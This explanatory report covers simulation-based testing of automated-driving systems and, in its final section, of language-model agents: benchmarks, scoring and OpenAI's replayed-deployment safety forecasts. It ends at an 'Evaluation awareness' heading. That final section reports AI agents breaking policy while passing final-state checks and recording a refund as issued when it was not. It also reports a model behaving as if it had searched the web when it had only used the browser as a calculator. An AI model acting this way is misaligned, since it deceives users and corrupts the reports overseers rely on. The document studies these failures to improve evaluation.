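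This is a reason for caution about the Department of Defense's advice to start with fast, simple simulations and use them to narrow the later tests. The advice saves time if the simple simulator is reliable about the scenarios it rules out. A team can check this by rerunning a random sample of the discarded scenarios in the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators will agree, and used the simple one only for those scenarios. In the same search time, they found on average about twice as many confirmed failures as with the detailed simulator alone. They confirmed the failures in a simulator, so the size of the gain in live tests is unknown.

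Even two detailed commercial simulators can lead engineers to different diagnoses of the same system. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one pedestrian-warning system in two such simulators, using little more than a straight street and a pedestrian who crosses from the right. Searches found dangerous scenarios in both, but the only condition that made failure likely in both was a car speed above 72 km/h. An engineer with only one simulator might have spent weeks on a weakness, tied to a particular walking speed or angle, that did not appear in the other.

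Part of the difference came from how the researchers had connected the simulators. In one set-up, the receiving program was too slow and lost one message in five. The researchers repeated each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They concluded that the lost messages had not affected this result, because neighbouring messages were almost identical. That is plausible for messages 40 milliseconds apart, but losing a one-off message, such as a brake command, could matter.

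### Good scores on stored data, poor driving in closed loop

Tests on stored data usually cost less than closed-loop simulation, but earlier comparisons showed that their scores can be a poor guide to driving. The difference can be large on a task as simple as turning. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used stored-data benchmark, where they planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. In closed loop, those four completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient.

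Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns, so the turns themselves were not unreasonable. The car hit another vehicle in only about one in ten failed turns, so traffic was not the main problem. In the rest, the car left the road, ran into something beside it, stopped or did not take the turn.

Gao and colleagues also found experimental evidence for the snowball effect described in the first section. When they placed one model at positions from the human drive, its plan strayed noticeably from the human path in 2% to 3% of the frames inside a junction. The share rose to 12% when the model continued from positions it had reached on its own.

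They then turned the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction, which made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the car pointed to one particular side. Moving the car five centimetres sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the heading of the plans during failed turns rescued 36 out of 71, while a correction of the same size in a random direction rescued three. Small heading errors inside the junction therefore caused many of the failures, and a test that always returns the car to the human path can't reveal them.

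The scores also depended heavily on the simulator. One model completed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, and a second model's results ranged from 28% to 66%. The developers of five models had trained them or reported results on one of the three benchmarks. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. The benchmarks contain different streets, so the simulators alone do not explain the gap. The gap is still a good reason to keep one simulator away from the developers until the formal test, just as testers keep an independent set of images.

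In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that process both images and language, models that did better on basic stored-data tasks generally drove better in closed-loop tests. The ability to answer harder questions about traffic was a weaker guide. The rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for recognising and locating things in a scene, 0.60 for combining that information and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

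A safety score can also be a weak guide if every candidate does well on it. When Wang and colleagues compared eight planners, the stored-data score for avoiding collisions had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving, while the score for making progress reached 0.83. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by.

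Closed-loop scores also depend on the scoring rules. One of those planners scored 66 on a closed-loop benchmark when slow driving counted against the main score, and 74 under rules that recorded speed separately and allowed more time. A team comparing a new result with a published one should therefore check the scoring rules as well as the benchmark's name.

### Realistic enough for what?

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged whether a simulator was realistic enough for the particular claim they wanted to support. A simulator adequate for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, and software simulation alone cannot expose hardware failures or communication delays.

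The results with the model car fit that view. When the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulator predicted the real outcome and most of the path. But the same simulator was useless for judging how the network would react to the camera on the harder layout. Even for one rig, then, a simulator can be good enough for some tests and not for others.

The interviewees worried particularly about perception, because lighting, shadows, reflections and surface materials are difficult or expensive to simulate, and a perception error can spread to planning and control. The companies keep adding scenarios from road data and automatic generators, but the interviewees knew of no established way to tell when there were enough.

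Nine interviews can't show how common these practices are. The researchers found seven of the participants through existing contacts and relied on what people told them without inspecting test records. The study is more useful as a description of how experienced testers reason than as evidence that their judgements are correct.

A team can apply that reasoning by writing down each claim and the parts of the test it depends on. "The car brakes after every confirmed detection" depends mainly on software, which runs unchanged in the simulator. "The detector finds pedestrians in rain at dusk" depends on the simulated camera, rain and pedestrians' coats. "The car stops within 14 metres" depends on tyres and brakes. The same simulated run could strongly support the first claim and barely support the other two.

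### What simulation shows for each type of fault

The strength of the evidence varies by type of fault. Studies have compared simulated perception tests directly with tests on a real car. None of the studies above measured wear or human use, so the judgement about those two is based on what a software-in-the-loop test leaves out.

Engineers can weaken simulated brakes to imitate wear, which the simulation does not produce on its own. If worn brakes slow the car by 5.6 metres per second every second instead of 7, the stopping distance from 14 metres per second rises from 14 metres to 17.5. A simulator can show whether the system still brakes early enough, but not how quickly the real brakes will wear or whether dirt will build up on the camera at the same time.

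Simulated tests also miss how real drivers respond to the system. A scripted driver can brake after one second, but the test won't show whether real drivers panic, switch the system off after a few needless stops or start to rely on it too much. A search can find a surprising combination of speed, light and rain because the simulator already contains all three, but it can't find a failure caused by something that nobody put into the simulator.

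The table applies to a software-in-the-loop test of the emergency-braking system.

| Type of fault | Example | What simulation shows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | The brake module ignores a confirmed detection | Well, because the real code runs | Song and colleagues report that software simulation can suffice for some functions, though this rests on interviews |
| Interface | Two parts use different units for speed | Well for connections that the rig shares with the car, and not at all for those it replaces | An emulator hid Starliner's thruster fault, and a test link lost 20% of messages in the 2020 study by Borg and colleagues |
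| Timing | The answer arrives too late on the car's computer | Partly, if the team adds delays measured on that computer | The interviewees of Song and colleagues use hardware tests to find delays |
| Planning | The car swerves too late or turns too wide | Fairly well in closed loop, and poorly on stored data | Gao and colleagues found turn failures that stored-data tests had missed. With true obstacle positions, the model car of Lambertenghi and colleagues passed in both simulation and reality, but no planning fault was there to be found |
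| Perception | The detector misses a dark coat in rain | Partly, with errors in both directions | In the model-car study, the network failed 5 of 5 simulated and 0 of 5 real runs on one track, and 0 of 3 simulated and 3 of 3 real runs on another |
| Wear | Brakes weaken or a camera mount loosens | Only the effects of wear that the team has put into the simulator | No direct measurement, but the test contains no physical parts that could wear |
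| Human use | Drivers switch the system off after needless stops | Hardly at all | No direct measurement, but the test contains no real driver |
| Unforeseen events | An object or behaviour that nobody modelled | Not at all, though a search can find new combinations of known factors | The interviewees of Song and colleagues have no reliable way to tell when their scenarios are sufficient |

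## Checking the simulator and combining simulated with live results

A simulator can be accurate for planning but inaccurate for perception, as the model-car study showed, so a team has to check it for one stated use by comparing its results with those of live runs. The team can also use live runs to correct the simulator's predicted failure rate.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024), which covers the whole US Department of Defense, applies verification and validation to the simulator rather than to the system under test. Verification checks whether the simulator matches its design and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation, the official approval for that use, is based on evidence from both.

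Suppose the designers specify that full braking slows the simulated car by 7 metres per second every second. The simulated car should then stop from 14 metres per second in 14 metres. If it does, this part of the simulator passes verification. If the real car needs 16 metres to stop from the same speed, the simulator is not valid for claims about stopping distance.

DoD Manual 5000.102 (2024) adds a detailed procedure for simulations whose results replace live data in an operational or live-fire test. The manual does not cover simulators that developers use only for daily debugging. The instruction covers almost any simulation that supports a department decision, but the effort can vary with that decision's importance and risk. Within the integrated test team, a working group led by a modelling and simulation expert does most of the planning.

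The group starts by stating the intended use. A full statement names the problem, how the team will run the simulation and the kind of output it needs. For the braking system, it might read: "Estimate how often the car hits a pedestrian crossing a two-lane road in daylight at up to 70 km/h, from 10,000 random software-in-the-loop runs, to decide whether track trials can begin." The organisation that will accredit the simulator also sets its criteria, including how much uncertainty it will accept, before anyone has seen a comparison.

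Next, the group chooses which quantities to compare and explains why each one matters. For the braking system, these could be when the detector first reports the pedestrian, the delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance and the final verdict. Other details, such as the colour of the sky, matter only if they affect one of these quantities.

The group must then list the conditions it will vary and any fixed conditions that could affect the result. If every live trial uses the same dummy in the same light coat, anyone who later relies on the simulator for dark coats needs to know that.

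For the paired runs, the team matches speed, distance, light and software version as closely as it can and spreads the pairs over as much of the operating range as possible. It calculates in advance how many pairs it needs. If the simulator's verdict is wrong in 5% of scenarios, 59 randomly chosen pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement.

The DoD manual forbids validating a simulator with the data its builders used to create or fit it. If engineers adjust simulated tyres until they reproduce ten real braking tests, a good match with those tests is almost guaranteed. The team needs new tests to find out whether the tyres behave realistically at other speeds or on wet roads.

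When comparing simulated and live results, the team should look at spread as well as averages, as the Department of Defense advises in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Suppose the simulated car's stopping distance is always within a few centimetres of 14 metres. The real car also averages 14 metres, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead, the simulated car never hits the pedestrian, but the real car does in about one run in four, assuming a normal distribution.

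More simulated runs reduce random error but not constant error, such as the error from simulated brakes that always act too early. The validation report must therefore estimate both.

The team also has to record where it may not use the simulator. Suppose it tested the real car only up to 50 km/h but wants simulated results at 70 km/h. The manual allows a team to extrapolate from physical laws if it understands the limits and states the uncertainty. Extrapolating is reasonable for the brakes, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed while the tyres' grip stays the same. It is much less reasonable for the detector, because its behaviour follows no comparable law.

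Without live data, a team can check the simulator by varying the inputs to see which ones matter, comparing it with a more detailed simulator or asking experts. It can also validate the parts separately, for example by testing the brakes on a bench and the camera in a laboratory, and then check the connections between them. If these methods are too weak for the intended use, the accrediting organisation may refuse to approve the simulator for those conditions.

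The final record must name the simulator's version, the intended use, the criteria, the data, the known limits and the person or organisation that made the decision. In programmes the Pentagon's test office oversees, the simulator must be accredited before the simulated runs that count, unless the office grants a waiver. A simulator validated for one purpose needs a new review before it is used for another.

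Teams are supposed to keep improving the simulator by predicting the result of each live test, running the test and correcting the simulator where the prediction was wrong. Each correction reduces the data available for validation, since the team can't validate the new version with the runs that prompted the change. Retraining the AI component can also make earlier validation unreliable, even if the simulator hasn't changed, because a flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old detector may affect the new one. It would be sensible to repeat a few pairs of live and simulated runs after each major retraining.

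Civil regulators also address this problem. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, include a credibility assessment for virtual testing. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving also cover how to evaluate virtual toolchains, the connected programs that make up a simulated test. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue in their mapping study that researchers still need to turn such aims into measurable limits for specific claims. The US military rules similarly leave each team to decide how large a difference in stopping distance is acceptable.

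### What 235 studies measured

The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that published research rarely compares simulated and real verdicts. In 76% of the 235 papers it covers, researchers try to reduce the reality gap, and 94% report some form of validation or measurement, but most of the measurements cover only one part of the problem.

The study groups the main measures into four families. Sensor data and perception appear in 107 papers, the behaviour of the driving system in 96, vehicle dynamics in 37 and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Only 61 papers report measures from more than one family, nine from at least three and three from all four. Just eight report a pass/fail rate or how often the automated system disengaged. The study covers only peer-reviewed papers published in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

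Many of the perception papers measure how closely simulated images resemble real ones. An image error changes the verdict only if it alters what the driving system does, and alters it enough to turn a pass into a failure, but a similarity score does not test either condition.

Parts of the image that don't matter may also dominate the score. In an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, a distant pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high takes up about 0.3% of the area. A simulator could reproduce the road, sky and trees almost perfectly but draw the pedestrian's outline too sharply. The whole image would still score well, even though the detector would find the pedestrian too easily.

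Conversely, a difference that no image score measures can change the test result. A timing error of 50 milliseconds moves a car travelling at 14 metres per second by 70 centimetres. That doesn't matter if the car normally stops five metres short, but it can cause a collision if the usual gap is half a metre.

More realistic images can make the simulated and real verdicts agree less. Suppose blurred simulated images delay detection by 0.2 seconds, but the simulated brakes are too strong and make up for the delay, so the simulated car stops where the real one does. If engineers sharpen the images but leave the brakes alone, the simulated car will stop too early and may pass tests that the real car fails.

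Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish all four counts from paired runs: both pass, both fail, only the real system fails, and only the simulated one fails. They also suggest reporting routine scenarios separately from those close to the pass limit. A simulator that matches the real system in 99 out of 100 easy scenarios may still be useless for scenarios near that limit.

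### Alternating cheap and accurate tests

The Department of Defense advises using inexpensive simulations to choose the conditions for accurate tests. Its September 2025 guidebook recommends doing this as part of a repeating cycle, alternating between methods that cover many conditions and methods that cover few conditions accurately. The first group includes tests of the AI component alone, simulations that run faster than real time and, where possible, mathematical analysis. The second includes simulations with real people, tests that mix live and simulated elements, and operational tests.

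A cycle begins with cheap runs on one important component, such as the detector and the camera that supplies its images. The team then runs accurate tests of the conditions where the outcome is still uncertain. If the accurate results match the cheap ones, the team adds another component or a wider range of conditions and starts a new cycle. If the results differ, the cause is usually a faulty assumption or model in the cheap tests, according to the department. The team repairs it and repeats the affected runs before going further. For example, if the real car reacts half a second later than the simulated one in rain, the team would correct the simulated rain or camera and rerun every rainy scenario, including those that had passed.

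The comparison of simple and detailed simulators showed that testing in a simple simulator can rule out scenarios in which the system would still fail. Estimating a failure rate is also difficult because the system fails more often in the tests a team selects than in ordinary encounters, so the raw failure rate from those tests is too high.

Both problems have a fairly simple remedy. Suppose the simulator classes 90% of scenarios as easy and 10% as close. The team chooses 50 scenarios at random from each group and runs them live. One easy scenario and 20 close ones end in a collision. The simple failure rate is 21%, but the rate for the original mix is

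0.9 × 1/50 + 0.1 × 20/50 = 5.8%

The collision in the "easy" group is also a useful discovery, because a team that had tested only close scenarios would have missed it.

### Correcting the simulated failure rate

When a team chooses all its live scenarios at random, it can combine the two kinds of evidence more directly. It runs N scenarios only in simulation and another n scenarios both in simulation and live. If it counts a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, the corrected failure rate is

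p = (average simulated result over N runs) + (average of real minus simulated over n pairs)

On average, the first term equals the simulator's failure rate and the second equals the real rate minus the simulator's rate, so their sum equals the real rate. This holds even for a very poor simulator, provided both sets of scenarios are random samples from the same mix.

A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise. The variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one test series to another, is the sum of two parts because the team uses separate runs for each term:

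variance ≈ σs²/N + σd²/n

Here σs² is the variance of a single simulated result, and σd² is the variance of the difference within a pair. With 10,000 simulated runs, the first term is usually negligible, so the precision depends on how much the difference between simulated and live results varies across scenarios.

Suppose the braking system fails in six of 100 live runs. These runs alone give a failure rate of 6%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The table shows how two invented simulators would change that result if each produces failures at the same rate over 10,000 runs as it does in the paired runs.

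| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 4 | 1 |
| Only the real car fails (false confidence) | 2 | 5 |
| Only the simulated car fails (false alarm) | 0 | 1 |
| Both pass | 94 | 93 |
| Simulated failure rate over 10,000 runs | 4% | 2% |
| Correction from the pairs | +2 points | +4 points |
| Corrected failure rate | 6% | 6% |
| Variance of the difference, σd² | 0.0196 | 0.0584 |
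| Standard error | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Live runs that would give the same precision | About 280 | About 96 |

With simulator A, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.0384/10,000 + 0.0196/100, or about 0.0002. The live runs alone give a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 / 100, or about 0.00056. This is 2.8 times as large, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 280 live runs. Simulator B misses most of the real failures and reports one that did not occur in the live runs. The differences between its results and the live results vary slightly more than the live results themselves, so the team gains no precision from 10,000 simulated runs.

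Besides narrowing the estimate, the simulated runs can shift it. If simulator A had failed in 5% of the 10,000 runs instead of 4%, the corrected rate would be 7%, because the 100 live scenarios would appear to have been slightly easier than average. The live results alone could not have shown this.

Running simulator A more often soon stops helping. With 1,000 simulated runs, the live runs would be worth about 240, and with an unlimited number, about 290. The remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, and only more live runs or a better simulator can reduce it.

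The value of 280 is uncertain because it depends on only two disagreements in 100 pairs. At 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 7%, and at that rate simulator A would be no more useful than simulator B. A perfect match should be interpreted with even more caution. If all 100 pairs agreed, the formula would give σd² as zero, but the zero-failure bound would still allow disagreement in up to about 3% of scenarios.

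Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce the harm from a poor simulator by multiplying every simulated result by a weight. With the best weight, the variance becomes

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)) × σr²

where σr² is the variance of a single live result and ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results. If they are unrelated, the best weight is zero and the team is left with its live results. Simulator B has a correlation of about 0.26 and a best weight of 0.44, which would make its 100 live runs worth about 107. But that weight depends heavily on the one failure that occurred in both the simulated and the real run, so a cautious team would not count on the extra seven.

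Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation, but it leaves fewer pairs for the estimate. Suppose the original correlation is 0.5 and simulated runs are plentiful. If the team uses half its pairs for training, the correlation must rise above about 0.79 for the estimate to become more precise. Training on pairs from a related system leaves all the new system's pairs for the estimate, but it works only if what the model learns also holds for the new system.

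### Results with robots and vehicles

The best evidence on how much live testing this method can save comes from tests of a robot arm. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had the arm pick up and put down about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and built a simulated copy of each object from a single photograph.

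One of the two control policies makes random choices, so they used the same random seed in both runs to make the pairs comparable. They also averaged the simulated result over 20 starting points within a two-centimetre square, because a tiny shift in position can decide whether the arm grasps an object.

For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, and the researchers needed over 25% fewer live trials. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and they needed over 20% fewer.

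The general policy's result depended on the fourth of the four starting positions, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Simulation distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which attempts would fail within the easy group. A single correlation for a whole test programme can therefore hide conditions in which the simulator is useless.

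A saving of 20% to 25% makes 60 live runs as informative as 75 to 80 without simulation. This is modest compared with simulator A, whose correlation of 0.72 could make them as informative as about 115, by the formula of Luo and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Badithela and colleagues use a safer interval. Their method guarantees the stated confidence even in small samples, while the weighted method relies on a variance that the team has to estimate from the same few pairs.

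The comparison of the methods treated one simulator as "real" and another, with different lighting, as its simulation. As the number of simulated runs grew, the weighted method's intervals contained the true value less often. The true value was estimated from only 400 runs, so the test was not exact, but this drop is an important warning when failures are rare. A team that has seen six failures should prefer the wider interval.

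Even the stronger guarantee holds only if both sets of scenarios come from the same mix. The additional simulated objects came from an online library, not from the collection of real toys, though the researchers removed library objects whose type or shape had no real counterpart. If the remaining library objects were easier to grasp than the toys, the correction would not remove the resulting error.

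The evidence for vehicles is less specific. Luo and colleagues applied their method to an autonomous-driving simulator, a public driving dataset and a four-legged robot, and report consistently lower uncertainty than with real data alone. In 2026, *Beyond Binary Success* applied the unweighted estimator to robot manipulation, using three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes as the simulator.

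### Matching averages without matching runs

Developers often validate a simulator by showing that it ranks several systems correctly. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six robot policies, each over 90 matched sessions. A learned model generates a video of what would happen after each policy's actions, and GPT-5, a language model, judges whether the task succeeded. The predicted and real success rates correlate at 0.983 across the six policies.

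That is strong evidence that the model can help a developer choose between these policies, but not that it can predict a particular run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that agreement between averages does not establish that individual runs agree or that the result will hold for new kinds of policy. The generated video and the automatic judge can also be wrong, so a team needs to check each against real outcomes.

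Suppose a third simulator for the braking system and the real car each fail in six of the 100 paired scenarios, but never in the same one. Their failure rates match, but the pairs contain 12 disagreements, and the variance of the difference is 0.12, more than twice that of the live results. With the unweighted formula, the team's 100 live runs would give an estimate only as precise as 47 live runs would give alone. The simulator might still be good for comparing designs, but it would make this estimate of the failure rate worse.

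### Bayesian combination of test stages

In a Bayesian analysis, the team starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it after each stage of testing. The Department of Defense recommends this approach in its guidebook as a way to use prior knowledge.

For pass/fail tests, the calculation can be almost as simple as adding up runs. Suppose simulator A fails in 400 of 10,000 runs and the real car fails in six of 100. If the team treats all the runs as equal, the estimate is 406/10,100, or 4.0%, and the live results barely affect it. The team could instead count the simulated runs as only 50 live runs, with two failures, which raises the estimate to 8/150, or 5.3%. Statisticians call this kind of discounted evidence a power prior.

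The same method can include intermediate stages. A team might count 10,000 software-in-the-loop runs as 20 runs with 0.8 failures, and 200 vehicle-in-the-loop runs with ten failures as 100 runs with five. Adding the 100 live runs in full gives 11.8 failures in 220 runs, or 5.4%. A later stage usually warrants a smaller discount because more of the system is real, though in the model-car study the vehicle-in-the-loop test was as inaccurate for the neural network as software-in-the-loop simulation.

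The discount is hard to choose. When there are few live runs, it can determine the result, and a developer who wants a low failure rate has a reason to give the simulator more weight. The simple sum also ignores whether the real and simulated failures happened in the same scenarios. The simulator with six failures in the wrong scenarios would look ideal, because its average exactly matches the live rate.

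A better Bayesian model uses the paired runs to estimate how often disagreements occur. Suppose the team initially considers every rate of false confidence equally likely. After two cases in 100 pairs, its average estimate of the rate is 3/102, or 2.9%. After no cases in 100 pairs, it is 1/102, or about 1%, where the ordinary formula gives zero. This is an advantage when live runs are scarce and disagreements are rare.

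The corrected estimator is easier to defend for a formal pass decision when there are enough random pairs, because nobody has to decide in advance how far to trust the simulator. With only 10 or 20 live runs, a Bayesian analysis may be more useful, but the team should fix its starting assumptions before the live trials and report the result under several alternative assumptions.

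## When the component is a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses an action, such as looking up an order, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. To test an agent in simulation, a team runs it inside the real application code and simulates the users, tools, databases and websites it interacts with. The team doesn't have to model physical parts such as tyres or cameras, so it can test the same code that will go into service. The reality gap is mainly in how the simulated people and outside systems respond.

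### A customer-service agent in a mock shop

The widely used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find her order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, get her confirmation and submit the return. Its messages and tool calls affect what it sees next, so this is a closed-loop test.

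When the conversation ends, the test program compares the database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where the first term is 1 if the database is correct, the second is 1 if the agent gave the required information, and each is otherwise 0. A polite explanation therefore can't make up for a missing refund.

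Scoring an agent by the final state can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by submitting the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audits 1,368 runs of a retail test with this kind of scoring. In three of the address changes it examines, the agent acted after an earlier change should have locked the order. All three earned full marks because the final database was correct.

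A team can catch such cases with a list of forbidden actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives examples for customer service: cancelling an order without the customer's request or confirmation, revealing another customer's data, skipping identity checks, and making an exception because a customer pleads or threatens to complain. An agent that refuses a cancellation the policy forbids behaves correctly, even if the customer is unhappy.

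*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) combines both kinds of check in 555 business tasks. An agent passes only if it meets every condition set for the task, and it fails if it attempts a forbidden action, even if the tool blocks the attempt. In one run, the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed, but it had checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. The error showed only in the database, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Grading the replies alone would have overstated the success rates of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

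An agent that did nothing would pass every check for forbidden actions, so these checks aren't enough on their own either. On tasks with explicit restrictions, agents passed them in 91.2% of runs but met all the conditions in only 66.8%.

### What carries over from physical systems

Testers also need to set pass limits in advance for a language-model agent. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a person reviewed every run that an automatic grader had flagged. The testers also had to write rules for unclear cases, such as whether an internal rating of a customer is sensitive data once the agent sends it to that customer. Under one such rule, they counted another 33 runs across nine models as violations. This raised the share of runs with a violation from 17% to 22% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With a limit of 20%, that rule alone would have changed the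 model's result from a pass to a fail.

The tasks need checking too. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, τ-bench contains tasks that are impossible or have no single correct result. Banerjee and colleagues ran a reference solution to each of their tasks in a fresh copy of the environment to confirm that a correct agent could pass.

Real and simulated runs are harder to match for an agent than for a car. A braking scenario can start from the same speed and distance on the track and in the simulator, but a real customer and a simulated one will say different things from the first message. A team can instead compare success rates over several runs of each task, then correct the simulated rate as it would for a car.

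An agent also writes some of its own inputs. Its messages stay in the conversation, and it may save notes, files or records that it reads later. If it enters "refund issued" in a customer's record without issuing the refund, it may later treat that entry as proof that it did. Each run should therefore start from a fresh database. The agent should also have no access to the grading code or the expected answers.

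Repeating the same test gives different conversations because both language models choose their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

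In three rounds of the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the leading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged an 85.5% success rate and passed 78.2% of tasks every time. If every task had been equally difficult and the runs independent, it would have passed only about 63% every time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so developers can start with those.

### Simulated customers and real ones

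In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated customers predict an agent's results with people. They asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%.

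Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply order numbers and other details at once, while people often waited for the agent to ask. Messages from one model, GPT-4o, were polite 49% of the time, compared with 15% for people, and short 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. People also complained more directly when something went wrong.

Making a simulated customer more lifelike is difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one model to reflect their findings, and some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did, probably because the models followed their instructions poorly. A lower success rate therefore does not prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

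The choice of model to play the customer also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model and kept the agent the same. The agent's success rate on 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They also chose 18 tasks for people to try, three at each of six levels of agent success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was 50% by design, and with US participants the agent averaged 45.2%. The averages are close, but the results at individual levels differ widely. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

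Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They assigned each task a level based on five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. Some tasks at the bottom level would therefore have had higher success rates in a second set of simulated runs, even without people involved.

The simulated customers also represented some groups less well than others. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated and real rates differed by an average of about 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A team that reports only one simulated success rate will not see that some customers get worse service.

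Even with real customers, the pass or fail result from checking the final database may not match the customer's opinion of the run. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so some of these judgements may be mistaken, but a team should read a sample of the runs where the two disagree.

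Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every subject area. The team can then check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer with an earlier version in service can test a new one on real conversations instead of simulated customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The developers take a past conversation, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Other language models then count unwanted behaviour in 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The developers use the results to forecast the new model's behaviour in service, and can repeat the count after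 release to check the forecast.

This test is open-loop because the earlier conversation is fixed and no user responds to the new reply. In early trials, simulating more of the conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though it could matter more for an agent that works through a long task with a customer.

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got it right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, where the researchers finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

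The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service. If the test set-up had copied the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with the braking rig, checking the test set-up may improve the forecast more than adding scenarios.

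The method is also poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent uses tools, because the new model may give a command the old one never gave. Running that command on a live system could cause the harm the testers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have another language model write the tool's response.

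Researchers tested this kind of simulation on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A separate model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

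That result shows only that the responses looked real to one language model, but there is also encouraging evidence that the agent behaves the same way with simulated tools. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own work with such tools, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast from internal coding work, so the company now uses the method for its most advanced models.

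### Evaluation awareness

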